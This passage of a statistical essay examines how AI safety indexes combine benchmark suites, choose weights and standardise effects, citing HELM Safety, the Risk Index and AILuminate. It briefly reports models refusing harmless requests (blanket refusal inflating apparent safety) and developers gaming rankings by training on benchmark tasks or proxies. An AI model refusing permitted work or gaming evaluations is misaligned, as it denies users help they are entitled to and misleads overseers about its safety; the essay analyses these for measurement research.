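Model P refuses more than half of the harmless requests, and model R helps with more than half of the harmful ones. A hospital and a company that sells a writing assistant would probably choose different models, but neither could use the index to decide.

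Strictness cancels out of the average only if the suites that reward refusal and the suites that reward answering have equal total weight. The refusal factor in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* includes three benchmarks that reward refusal and one that rewards answering, so their plain average is d + s/2. A training method that made a model refuse ten percentage points more of both harmful and harmless requests would raise this average by five points without improving discernment.

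Models also seem to differ mainly in strictness. If discernment (d) and strictness (s) are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two scores is (Var(d) − Var(s)) / (Var(d) + Var(s)). A correlation of −0.7, about what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, would then imply that strictness has nearly six times the variance of discernment.

The two automatic weighting methods give opposite results here. If two standardised scores have a correlation of −0.7, the first principal component gives them weights of 0.71 and −0.71, so discernment cancels and the index measures strictness. Inverse-covariance weighting gives them equal weights, so strictness cancels and the index measures discernment. Two developers could therefore use the same data to publish "safety indexes" that measure different properties.

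Reversing the over-refusal score makes the index more consistent, but the index then counts every refusal of a harmless request as a point for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, and tested how well 25 selected questions could recover the ranking of models. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79 for the original scores and 0.96 after they reversed OR-Bench-Hard. The reversed version is a better measure of strictness than the original.

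Scoring safety and usefulness separately avoids this. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) plots 11 models on both axes, and the results suggest that one model's apparent safety comes partly from blanket refusal. Llama-3.1-8B does badly on both, so a low safety score doesn't imply a useful model. Safety on tests of harmful behaviour doesn't always conflict with helpfulness either. Among 17 models, Wang and colleagues found no correlation (−0.01) between safety on AgentHarm and the refusal of harmless prompts.

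### A test to run before merging suites

The test should use models like those the index will compare. For an experiment on a training method, that means models trained with the same procedure but different seeds or data.

1. Score every suite so that higher means better, and remove suites on which the models hardly differ. Desai and colleagues removed a benchmark if the gap between the best and the median model was less than 5% of the scale.
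2. Estimate each suite's reliability from random halves of its prompts, and correct the correlations between suites for it. A clearly negative correlation means that the suites should stay separate. A corrected correlation well below 1 means that they share only part of what they measure.
3. Score the stored responses again with a second judge. Two suites with the same aim but different judges should agree more than two suites with different aims and the same judge. This step is needed because a judge's consistent mistakes appear in both halves of a suite and make it look more reliable than it is.
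4. Compute partial correlations that adjust for capability. If little agreement remains, the suites may have nothing but capability in common.
5. With four or more suites, fit a single factor and compare the predicted correlations with the observed ones. Repeat this without each family of related models in turn.
6. If there are treated and untreated runs, check that the effects on the suites are proportional to their loadings.

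Suppose a developer has two refusal suites and two truthfulness suites. The refusal suites correlate at 0.8, the truthfulness suites at 0.7, and each refusal suite correlates at 0.3 with each truthfulness suite. If all four suites measured one property, 0.8 × 0.7 would equal 0.3 × 0.3, but the products are 0.56 and 0.09. The developer should therefore build separate indexes for refusal and truthfulness instead of averaging all four scores, even though all the correlations are positive.

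Small cohorts make the test much weaker. Wang and colleagues calculate that with 18 models, a correlation must be about 0.62 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer with 18 models could easily miss a moderate conflict between two suites, so finding no significant conflict does not justify merging them. Results from a larger cohort can help if the suites and judges are the same, but the developer has to assume the suites are related in the same way among the new runs.

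## Equal weights and weights chosen by judgement

Four public AI safety indexes use no estimated weights. Three rate models by averaging test scores, and the fourth rates companies by averaging experts' grades. Averaging avoids the statistical problems of the automatic methods, but it still requires decisions about weights.

### Four published indexes

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, publishes a Risk Index that averages models' scores on six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). The tests cover help with dangerous virology questions, vulnerability to jailbreaks, overconfidence on hard academic questions, lying under pressure, and deception and harmful actions in text-based games.

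*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, rates models by the mean of five test scores between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. BBQ, the test of social bias, counts exact matches with the right multiple-choice answer, and two judge models score the other four tests. They warn that the index can't show that a model is safe, because its tests don't cover all risks.

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) gives 17 models preliminary grades on an Alignment Index. EuroSafeAI describes the index as having four equally weighted dimensions, including historical accuracy and respect for human rights, but it lists only three scores for each model, and each total is the average of those three.

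The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts study the evidence, grade each company in the domains they know best, and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

| Index | Rates | Parts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Index | Models | 6 tests | Average of scores |
| HELM Safety | Models | 5 tests | Average of scores |
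| Alignment Index | Models | 4 dimensions (3 scores listed) | Average of scores |
| AI Safety Index | Companies | 6 domains | Average of experts' grades in each domain, then of the domains |

A company's grade can differ widely from its model's score. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 0.98 on HELM Safety, the highest of the eight models in the company index, but Alibaba Cloud's overall grade was D−. HELM Safety and the Risk Index are two of nine indicators in one domain. The others include user privacy and military use, and other domains cover matters such as governance and whistleblower protection.

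Even a plain average needs a rule for missing scores. Qwen3.6 had no result for the Risk Index's jailbreak test, so its average of 56.3 covers only five tests. It ranks just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 57.7. Any score above about 64 on the missing test would have put it behind Gemini, and five of the seven models with a result scored higher than that. HELM Safety's average of 0.87 for Gemini also leaves out a score of 0.00 on BBQ. Random guessing would get about a third of those questions right, so the zero probably comes from a failed run or unreadable answers. Counting it would lower the average to 0.70.

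### Three kinds of equal weighting

A developer who wants equal weights still has to decide what to average. In the running example, they could average the raw scores, the standardised scores, or the scores divided by their loadings. These indexes have error variances of about 0.11, 0.20 and 0.29 in suite A's points, compared with 0.08 for the best weights. For the raw scores, the calculation is the sum of the error variances divided by the square of the summed loadings:

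(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5) / (1 + 2 + 0.5)² = 0.11

Averaging the rescaled scores does worst here because dividing suite C's score by its loading of 0.5 doubles its noise. Averaging the raw scores does best only because the most reliable suite, B, happens to have the widest spread. If suite C's makers multiplied its scores by ten, the error variance of the raw average would rise to 0.80.

The nominal weight is the number that multiplies a suite's score in the formula. The effective weight is the share of the index's variance that the suite contributes:

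effective weight = nominal weight × covariance of the score with the index / variance of the index

Effective weights add up to 100%. In the running example, each suite has a nominal weight of one third, but the effective weights differ:

| What the developer averages | Effective weight of A | Effective weight of B | Effective weight of C | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 29% | 54% | 16% | 0.11 |
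| Standardised scores | 34% | 35% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Rescaled scores | 30% | 27% | 43% | 0.29 |

The differences are larger in published indexes. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists the scores of six models from November 2025. Scores on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, range from 0.40 to 0.98, while no score on the other four tests is below 0.92. HarmBench's nominal weight is 20%, but its effective weight among these models is 82%.

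By May 2026, the tested models had changed, and so had the effective weights. Among the seven models whose averages include all five tests, BBQ's effective weight was 48%, up from 5% in November, and HarmBench's was 33%. BBQ's increase may have little to do with prejudice, since one model scored 0.14 on the test, well below random guessing, and exact matching gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format.

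The Risk Index has the same problem. Among the seven models with complete scores, the virology test has an effective weight of 30%, while the two tests based on text games have 4% and 1%. But standardising the six tests first would not change the ranking of these models. It would mainly reduce the gap between the second and third models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, because Grok's very low rate of harmful actions in one set of games would count for more.

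Such gaps are common outside AI too. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) measure a component's importance by how much of the variation in the index it can explain alone, including variation it shares with other components. They applied this measure to five indexes, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found that a component's importance was very different from what the publishers had declared. Changing the nominal weights often couldn't fix this, because the components were correlated and negative weights weren't allowed.

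### When equal weights are good enough

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes the classic argument for equal weights. It describes an attempt to predict how professors would rate 111 psychology graduate students, using an admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Predictions with weights estimated by regression correlated at 0.38 with the ratings of students not used in the estimation. Equal weights on the standardised predictors gave 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements correlated at 0.19, but that figure comes from only 23 students.

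Estimated weights did worse because they partly fit chance patterns in the sample. Dawes concludes that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights. For six tests, that would be 90 to 120 models. This is only a rough guide for a safety index, since regression requires an observable outcome. Still, few developers have nearly that many independent models.

In the running example, equal weights on standardised scores give a slightly larger standard error than the best weights would in an experiment with 20 runs per group (0.35 instead of 0.33). In the paired design the standard error is 0.16 instead of 0.11, so the developer would need nearly twice as many pairs for the same precision. Badly estimated weights can be worse than equal weights. If chance led the developer to swap the best weights of A and B, the error variance would be 0.33, higher than under any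 of the three equal-weight rules.

Equal weights are also easy to explain and leave less room for tuning after the results are in. In the May 2026 Risk Index, Claude Opus 4.7 is safest at 34.8 and GPT-5.5 is second at 42.3. Dropping the virology test and counting the test of lying twice would put GPT-5.5 first at 29.9, with Claude Opus 4.7 second at 30.6.

Publishers can still influence the result through their choice of tests. Kaiyom and colleagues tried a version of HarmBench that adds automatically generated jailbreaks to the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary version, 0.90 to 0.85, but lower on the version with jailbreaks, 0.60 to 0.77. It therefore makes sense to fix the tests and scaling, as well as the weights, before seeing any scores.

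Dawes relies on experts to choose relevant predictors and to know whether higher or lower scores are better for each. If higher scores on one suite go with less of the property, equal weights cancel part of the signal, as happens when an index mixes refusal and over-refusal. Adding an irrelevant suite, with a loading of zero, to the three standardised suites would also raise the error variance from 0.20 to 0.38.

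A plain average also gives more weight to any property that several suites measure. The developer can avoid this by first averaging the suites within each property and then averaging the property scores, as the Future of Life Institute does with its domains.

Standardising works badly for tests that have become too easy. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* marks the HELM Safety component of that name as saturated. The component has only 100 prompts, and the six models from November 2025 scored between 0.92 and 1.00. Such a test has little effect on differences between models' raw averages. Standardising would magnify differences of a few prompts until they counted about as much as the large differences on HarmBench.

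### Totals made of distinct parts

So far, the "best" weights have meant those that measure one hidden property with the least noise, but some indexes are totals of distinct things. In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) distinguish three kinds of indicator. Effect indicators depend on a latent variable. Causal indicators share a concept and influence a latent variable without fully determining it. Composite indicators combine to form a variable.

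The suites in the running example are effect indicators, because a change in η changes all their scores. An index of total harm from a model, by contrast, might add up fraud, leaks of private data and help with weapons without assuming that these have a common cause.

A developer can tell which kind of index they want by imagining that a model gets better at protecting private data and stays the same in every other way. If the index measures a common cause, the change in the privacy suite's score is an error, because the underlying property hasn't changed. If the index is a total, the model has become safer by definition. The developer can't use correlations between scores to choose between the two, because distinct harms may also rise and fall together if the same training affects them all.

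Researchers disagree about whether variables that cause or make up a concept can count as measures of it. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) call their defence of causal indicators, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, a minority report. A publisher can use a total for decisions without settling that dispute, but must justify its parts and their weights differently. For example, dropping a part changes what the index is about.

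The weights that minimise error are unsuitable for a total. If suite B in the running example tested for insults and suite C for help with biological weapons, insults would count twenty times as much as weapons, only because the insult test is more precise. The noise in suite C is a good reason to add prompts and judges to it, but it doesn't make help with weapons less important.

### Choosing the target before the weights

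Mihaly and colleagues separate the two questions in their work on teacher evaluation. Experts and others with a stake in the result first decide which outcomes matter and how much, and these value weights define the target. The weights on the observed scores are then estimated statistically to best predict that target.

Suppose a developer cares about weapons and fraud and gives them value weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each property has a latent spread of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ = 0.5. The weapons suite has a reliability of 0.5 and the fraud suite 0.9, both have loadings of 1, and their errors are independent. If R₁ is the reliability of the suite for the property being predicted and R₂ that of the other suite, the best weights for predicting one property are:

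own suite: (R₁ − R₁R₂ρ²) / (1 − R₁R₂ρ²)

other suite: (1 − R₁)R₂ρ / (1 − R₁R₂ρ²)

The prediction for weapons puts a weight of 0.44 on the weapons score and 0.25 on the fraud score. The prediction for fraud puts 0.89 on the fraud score and 0.03 on the weapons score. Combining the two predictions with the value weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives final weights of 0.355 for the weapons suite and 0.380 for the fraud suite. The developer cares four times as much about weapons, but the fraud score gets slightly more weight because it is precise and also gives some information about weapons. This index has a correlation of 0.81 with the target, compared with 0.75 if the value weights were applied directly to the scores.

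These weights are good for ranking models but bad for estimating what a training method does. A method that improved only weapons behaviour by one unit would raise the target by 0.8 and the index by 0.355. One that improved only fraud behaviour by one unit would raise the target by 0.2 and the index by 0.380. The fraud method would therefore score higher on the index, although the weapons method improves the target four times as much. For an experiment, the developer should estimate the effect on each property separately, multiply each effect by its value weight, and add the results.

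Mihaly and colleagues also warn that their method assumes low stakes. The index uses fraud partly as a proxy for weapons, so a company whose reputation depended on its score could raise that score by training against fraud without addressing weapons, the more important problem.

### Weighting harms by severity and exposure

Safety benchmarks give developers little help in choosing value weights. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues recommend borrowing from safety engineering, which treats risk as the severity of a harm times its likelihood.

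A failure rate on a benchmark isn't the likelihood of harm, because users make some requests much more often than others. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
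| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last two figures follow from the paper's formula, but its table gives about 11,500 and 1,200. With the corrected figures, the model refuses more than 80% of requests in every category, but exposure to sexual content is about 800 times as high as exposure to self-harm content. Exposure alone would make sexual content 85% of the total, so the result depends heavily on how severe each kind of failure is.

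Severity levels also need numerical weights. In a test of how models respond to teenagers with mental health problems, Yu and colleagues asked experts to convert four clinical levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One failure at the highest level therefore counts as much as ten at the second-lowest, compared with three if the weights were evenly spaced. Yu and colleagues argue that benchmark makers should say whose values the weights reflect, and that systematic disagreement between demographic groups about harm is information rather than noise.

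Weighting by exposure can also change what the index measures. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The harm estimate is useful for deciding which product to fix first, but it is a poor guide to which model behaves more safely in a given conversation.

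### When a good score offsets a grave failure

Even carefully chosen weights allow a high score on one test to make up for a low score on another. In November 2025, Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench but at least 0.92 on the other four HELM Safety tests, so its average was 0.84. In May 2026, GLM 5.1 averaged 0.81 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.80, but their low scores were on different tests. GLM had a perfect score on BBQ but 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests or helps with subtly harmful ones. DeepSeek had 0.49 on BBQ and 0.90 on XSTest.

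In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much gain on one test offsets a loss on another. With five equal weights, gains of 0.10 on each of four tests exactly offset a loss of 0.40 on the fifth. Munda (2012) reports the conclusion that weights meant to express importance require a rule for combining scores that doesn't allow such offsetting. Even with a weight of 0.8 on weapons safety, large enough gains on the other tests can outweigh any decline in it.

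Mihaly and colleagues describe one alternative, the conjunctive rule, which requires a minimum score on every criterion. With a minimum of 0.80 on each HELM Safety test, only two of the six models from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, would have passed.

But minimum scores are sensitive to noise. Suppose a model's true score is 0.85 on each of five tests, the required minimum is 0.80, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.05. The model has a 58% chance of failing at least one test, but only about a 1% chance that its average falls below 0.80. Developers who set minimums therefore need precise measurements of each property, which they can get by, for example, averaging several suites that measure it.

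A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is a compromise, but often a weak one. It would lower Grok-4's score only from 0.84 to 0.80. Any zero score also makes the mean zero, so Gemini's probable technical failure on BBQ would reduce its index to zero.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and finds that scores with similar names are calculated using several other rules. Some benchmarks weight tests by difficulty, and some withhold credit from a model that fails an integrity check. Others use a lexicographic rule, which compares models on the most important criterion first and uses the rest only to break ties. The benchmark NESSiE uses paired cases and gives credit only if a model withholds forbidden information in one and provides authorised information in the other. A model that always refuses would score 50% if the two cases were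 averaged, but zero under the joint rule.

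## What standardising does to an effect estimate

A standardised effect is an effect expressed in standard deviations of the observed scores. The standard deviation depends on the models tested and on the noise in their scores, so two reports can give different standardised effects for the same improvement. A gain of 0.4 standard deviations may therefore mean different things on different suites, even though it looks comparable because it has no unit.

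### Spread and noise in the denominator

On one suite, a latent effect of τ raises the average score by λτ points. The standard deviation of the scores within a group is √(λ²ψ + σ²), so:

standardised effect = λτ / √(λ²ψ + σ²)

Because reliability is λ²ψ / (λ²ψ + σ²), this is the same as:

standardised effect = (τ / √ψ) × √reliability

The first factor is the effect in standard deviations of the latent property. The second is at most 1, so noise makes the effect look smaller, which statisticians call attenuation. Standardising has the advantage that neither factor changes if a suite's makers multiply all its scores by ten, but it also makes the result depend on the latent spread and the reliability as well as on τ.

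Suppose three reports test the same method on suite A, and the method's latent effect is 0.5 points on that suite's scale in all three. The second report uses a noisier judge, and the third tests a more varied cohort.

| Report | ψ | σ² | Reliability | Effect in points | Standardised effect | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
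| Noisier judge | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| More varied cohort | 4 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Anyone comparing the standardised effects would think the method worked 1.7 times as well in the first report as in the third. The third report has the most reliable scores but the smallest standardised effect. A larger ψ raises reliability but lowers τ/√ψ, and the second change always outweighs the first because a larger ψ increases the denominator of the standardised effect.

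Fu and Green object to standardising because the resulting estimate depends on measurement error. In their example, two very large studies have the same latent effect and use the same measures, but one has much more measurement error. The standardised estimates differ, while the raw effects on any one measure agree on average. Fu and Green also cite simulations by Blair and colleagues in which three common kinds of standardised index all failed to recover a known parameter.

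Both kinds of distortion can be large. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied how well language-model judges distinguish AI systems on tests of general quality, not safety. On a set of questions chosen to separate systems well, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores across the full set of systems, but only 1.9% among ten current frontier models. If the other sources of variance stayed the same, the standard deviation of true quality among the frontier models was about a third of that in the full set, so the same improvement would be about three times as large when measured in those standard deviations. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%.

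*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77 for single scores from two judge models. If τ/√ψ = 0.5, this much noise would reduce the standardised effect to 0.38 and 0.44 respectively. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of a judge's random variation, so judge noise should usually reduce a suite's standardised effect by less.

In a single small experiment, chance affects the estimate more than either distortion does. With 20 runs per group, a standardised effect has a standard error of about 0.32. An 80% chance of distinguishing 0.41 from 0.24 would require about 1,000 runs per group in each report. Averaging many studies reduces the chance error but not the distortion.

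### Hedges's correction

The correction in the last column of the table comes from *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators* (Hedges, 1981), which is also a good source for the case for standardising. Its example is an experiment with 33 third-grade classes in two school districts, where some classes received a programme to teach learning skills. The districts used different achievement tests, with different means and variances, so nobody could simply pool the scores.

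Hedges assumed that every test was a linear transformation of one common scale and that the experiments otherwise differed only in sample size. Under these assumptions, the true standardised effect is the same in every experiment. The estimates were 0.157 in one district and 0.370 in the other. After a small-sample correction and weighting by sample size, the combined estimate was 0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.93. The example shows how to combine two tests, but it provides little evidence about whether the programme worked.

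The small-sample correction matters for AI developers, who often have few training runs. The estimated standard deviation varies by chance, and dividing by it makes the effect too large on average. With five runs per group and a standard deviation from the untreated runs only, the overestimate is about 25%. Averaging many such studies doesn't help, because the average then "estimates the wrong quantity more precisely". The remedy is to multiply the effect by approximately:

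1 − 3 / (4m − 1)

Here m is the degrees of freedom of the standard deviation. With 20 runs in each group and a standard deviation pooled across both, m is 38 and the correction is only 2%.

Hedges shows that, with measurement error, the observed standardised effect equals the error-free effect times the square root of reliability, so dividing by that square root recovers the error-free effect. In the report with the noisier judge, 0.29 / √0.33 gives 0.50, which matches the base case.

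In the report with the more varied cohort, the correction gives 0.24 / √0.89, or 0.25. It removes the noise from the denominator but leaves the latent spread, and this cohort's latent standard deviation is 2 instead of 1. The figure of 0.25 correctly describes the effect relative to that cohort. It doesn't match the other two figures because the cohorts differ in more than scale and sample size, which violates Hedges's assumption.

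The correction divides the effect and its standard error by the same number, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence. In the report with the noisier judge, the standard error rises from about 0.32 to 0.55.

### Which reliability to use

Reliabilities estimated from reruns or random halves of a suite are too high if the judge makes consistent mistakes. Suppose suite A's error variance of 0.5 consists of 0.4 from the judge consistently misreading some models' style and 0.1 from chance. The estimated reliability is then (1 + 0.4) / 1.5, or 0.93, and the correction raises the standardised effect from 0.41 to only 0.42 instead of 0.50. Correcting with the split-half reliabilities of at least 0.96 that Wang and colleagues found for agent benchmarks would change an effect by no more than about 2%, even though those benchmarks barely agreed with each other.

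Hedges calls this second problem invalidity. The test has a factor of its own, which other tests of the same thing don't share. If the treatment affects only the common factor, the developer should divide by the test's correlation with that factor. Another measure X of the common factor can supply this correlation, provided that X has no factor of its own and its reliability is known:

corrected effect = standardised effect × √(reliability of X) / (correlation of X with the suite)

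With suite B as X, this gives 0.41 × 0.95 / 0.78, or 0.50. The result would be wrong if A and B shared a judge, because their correlated errors would make A look more valid than it is.

If the treatment also affects the suite's own factor, the standardised effect can be too small or too large. In the base case, if the method also added 0.11 points to suite A without making models safer, this would exactly offset the attenuation. The uncorrected effect would then equal the true value of 0.50, and correcting it for unreliability would raise it to 0.61.

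The correction also depends on which judges a researcher considers acceptable. Anand estimated how reliable MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, would be with a single judge and unlimited questions. The estimate was 0.60 when the judge could be any of nine models and 0.80 when it could be any of six current ones. Correcting an observed effect of 0.30 would give 0.39 with the first estimate and 0.34 with the second. A corrected effect therefore needs a note on how the researcher estimated reliability and which judges the estimate covers.

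### Which standard deviation to divide by

Reports also differ in whose standard deviation they use. These are four possible results for the base case, where the effect is 0.5 points:

| Source of the standard deviation | Standard deviation | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated runs | 1.22 | 0.41 |
| Treated and untreated runs together | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| Score differences within pairs of runs | 1.05 | 0.48 |
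| A reference cohort with ψ = 4 | 2.12 | 0.24 |

The education researcher Gene Glass proposed dividing by the control group's standard deviation. If an experiment compares several treatments with one control group, every effect is then divided by the same number, and equal raw effects remain equal. Hedges prefers to pool the variances within the two groups when the population variances are equal, because this gives a more precise estimate. But safety training could easily make models more alike. If it reduced ψ from 1 to 0.25 among the treated runs, the pooled standard deviation would fall to 1.06 and the standardised effect would rise from 0.41 to 0.47, with no change in the average improvement. In that case, the control group's standard deviation is the safer choice.

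Dividing an effect by the standard deviation of all the runs, treated and untreated, shrinks the standardised effect because the gap between the groups adds to the variance. This hardly matters for an effect of 0.5 points, but an effect of 3 points would be 2.45 standard deviations of the untreated runs and only 1.55 of the full sample. With equal groups, an effect standardised by the full sample cannot exceed 2.

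In a paired experiment, software may divide the effect estimate by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. This standard deviation leaves out most of the variation between runs, so the standardised effect reflects the precision of the design more than the size of the improvement. For the index with the best weights, the standardised effect would be 0.98, compared with 0.48 using the standard deviation of the untreated runs.

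A fixed reference cohort avoids most of these problems. If every report divides its effects on suite A by 2.12, standardising is only a change of unit, much like choosing an anchor suite. The cohort doesn't have to resemble the models in the experiment, but all reports must use the same published number and the suite can't change.

AILuminate's grades also depend on a fixed reference, although they use a ratio instead of a standard deviation. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many. For example, a system with violations in 1.2% of its responses would be "Good" if the reference had violations in 2%. If a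 later version of the benchmark used a safer reference, with violations in 0.7% of responses, the same system would be "Fair".

The benchmark's technical paper, *AILuminate* (2025), therefore requires companies that publish a grade to state the benchmark version and to label results from retired versions as obsolete. It also warns that the error band around one result can span several grades, so a change of grade may be due to noise.

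### Standardising the index again

Many researchers standardise each suite, combine the results into an index, and then divide the index by its own standard deviation. In the running example, this has the following effect:

| Index | Effect on the index | After dividing by the index's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-covariance weights | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Equal weights on standardised scores | 0.39 | 0.46 |
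| First principal component | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Best weights | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The second step is useful because it removes the inflation in the principal component's effect. Each figure in the last column is τ/√ψ times the square root of the index's reliability, so the figures now differ only because some indices are noisier than others.

For the same reason, adding suites can increase the standardised effect. The method's effect is 0.41 on suite A alone and 0.48 on the best index of all three suites, although the models are the same. A reader comparing a one-suite report with a three-suite report could therefore attribute a larger effect to better training when it came from better measurement.

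### When a new model joins a leaderboard

Leaderboards often rescale scores too, and some of the rescaling rules depend on which models are present. Suppose models K, L and M score 90, 80 and 70 on one suite and 70, 78 and 74 on another. A fourth model then joins with scores of 85 and 30. The table shows how K and L score under four rules, each averaged over the two suites.

| Rule | K before | L before | K after | L after |
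|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 80 | 79 | 80 | 79 |
| Z-score | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Win rate | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A z-score is a model's score minus the mean for all models on the leaderboard, divided by their standard deviation. Min-max scaling gives the lowest model 0 and the highest 1. Under both rules, the newcomer's very low score widens the spread of scores on the second suite, so L's advantage there counts for less and K takes the lead.

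In this example, a model's win rate is the share of models it equals or beats, including itself, as defined in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The newcomer's 85 on the first suite falls between K's and L's scores, so it adds one more model that K beats and L doesn't. Its low score on the second suite doesn't matter for K and L. Two models' win rates can therefore move apart or together even when neither model changes.

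The size of an effect measured in win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. A training method that raises a model's score by five points might not change its win rate at all if no other model scores in that range, but the same gain could move the model past a dozen others on a crowded leaderboard.

Win rates do make a benchmark harder to game. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, a typical model would need 22 tasks under win rates and 13 under a plain average. But HELM Capabilities, a sister leaderboard to HELM Safety, adopted mean scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison.

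The HELM Safety index of Kaiyom and colleagues also avoids the problem, because a new model leaves the other models' averages unchanged. Min-max scaling can be equally stable if its limits don't come from the models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a leaderboard that gives random guessing 0 points and uses the highest possible score as the upper limit. On a test with three answer options, the formula is:

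scaled score = (raw score − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

This multiplies every effect by 1.5, so a reader who knows the limits can easily convert it back. Converting between raw and scaled scores is harder when a test has several parts with different numbers of options. In the forum thread *Raw results to normalized results*, Ilyasch2 asked how to get from the raw score of one such test to its scaled score, after several methods had failed. The answer was to scale each part separately using its own guessing rate, which requires the scores on the parts as well as the total.

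### When standardised effects are comparable

Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by λ gives:

standardised effect = τ / √(ψ + σ²/λ²)

Uncorrected standardised effects from two reports are therefore comparable exactly when ψ + σ²/λ² is the same in both, with τ and ψ in the same unit. Equal spread and equal noise are enough, but a difference in one can also offset a difference in the other. For example, a cohort with ψ = 2.5 and σ²/λ² = 0.5 has the same total as one with ψ = 1 and σ²/λ² = 2, so an effect of 0.5 points would be 0.29 in both. After a valid correction for unreliability, only ψ has to match. If both reports instead divide by the same fixed value, neither ψ nor σ²/λ² has to match, provided the suite works the same way in both.

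Some comparisons don't need these conditions. Like the choice of anchor, standardising changes neither whether an effect is zero nor, if both effects have the same denominator, the ratio between two methods' effects in one report. A second method with a latent effect of 1.0 would look twice as effective as the first in all three reports. Developers could therefore make their results easier to compare by including a well-known method as a baseline, but this works only if the baseline has a similar latent effect in each study.

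The case for standardising is strongest when reports have no suite in common. Suppose the models in two reports improved equally, but one report uses only suite B and the other only suite C. The raw effects are 1.0 and 0.25 points, a ratio of four to one. The standardised effects are 0.48 and 0.29, a ratio of less than two to one, and correcting for unreliability makes both 0.50. Fu and Green's objection concerns studies that share their measures, while Hedges's example concerns studies that don't, so both can be right.

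Anand's results also show why raw points are a poor unit for comparing suites. The smallest detectable difference was 0.63 points on a five-point scale for MT-Bench and 0.71 for Arena-Hard, so MT-Bench looked more sensitive. But systems' scores were closer together on MT-Bench. Measured in standard deviations of the differences between systems, the smallest detectable difference was 2.67 for MT-Bench and only 1.57 for Arena-Hard.

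A simulation study, *Meta-Analytic Statistical Inferences for Continuous Measure Outcomes*, found that standardised effects were less biased than raw ones under most conditions, and were more efficient. The two performed equally well when the data were normal, the variances were equal and the true effect was the same in every study. However, the researchers defined the simulated effects in standard deviations, so the results are weak evidence about studies that share the same raw effect but differ in spread.

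That difference in spread is the main weakness of the defence. Readers can't tell from two reports with no suite in common whether the cohorts have the same ψ, although models that both groups have tested could help. Equal spread is plausible if both developers start from the same base model and vary the same things between runs, but not if one tests runs that differ only in random seed and the other tests models from many companies. If ψ is 0.04 in the first cohort and 4 in the second, a 0.5-point improvement is 2.5 latent standard deviations in the first report and 0.25 in the second.

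### What a report should publish

Multiplying a standardised effect on a single suite by its denominator converts it back to points. In the report with the more varied cohort, 0.24 × 2.12 gives the original effect of 0.5 points. For an index, the denominator isn't enough to recover the effect on each suite. An effect of 0.39 on an equally weighted index could come from effects of 0.41, 0.48 and 0.29 on the three suites, or from an effect of 1.17 on one suite and none on the others.

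Many papers leave out even basic details. In Anand's audit of papers from 2024 to 2026 that compared systems with a language-model judge, about 46% reported any measure of uncertainty and about 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. To let others convert its results, a report on a safety method should include:

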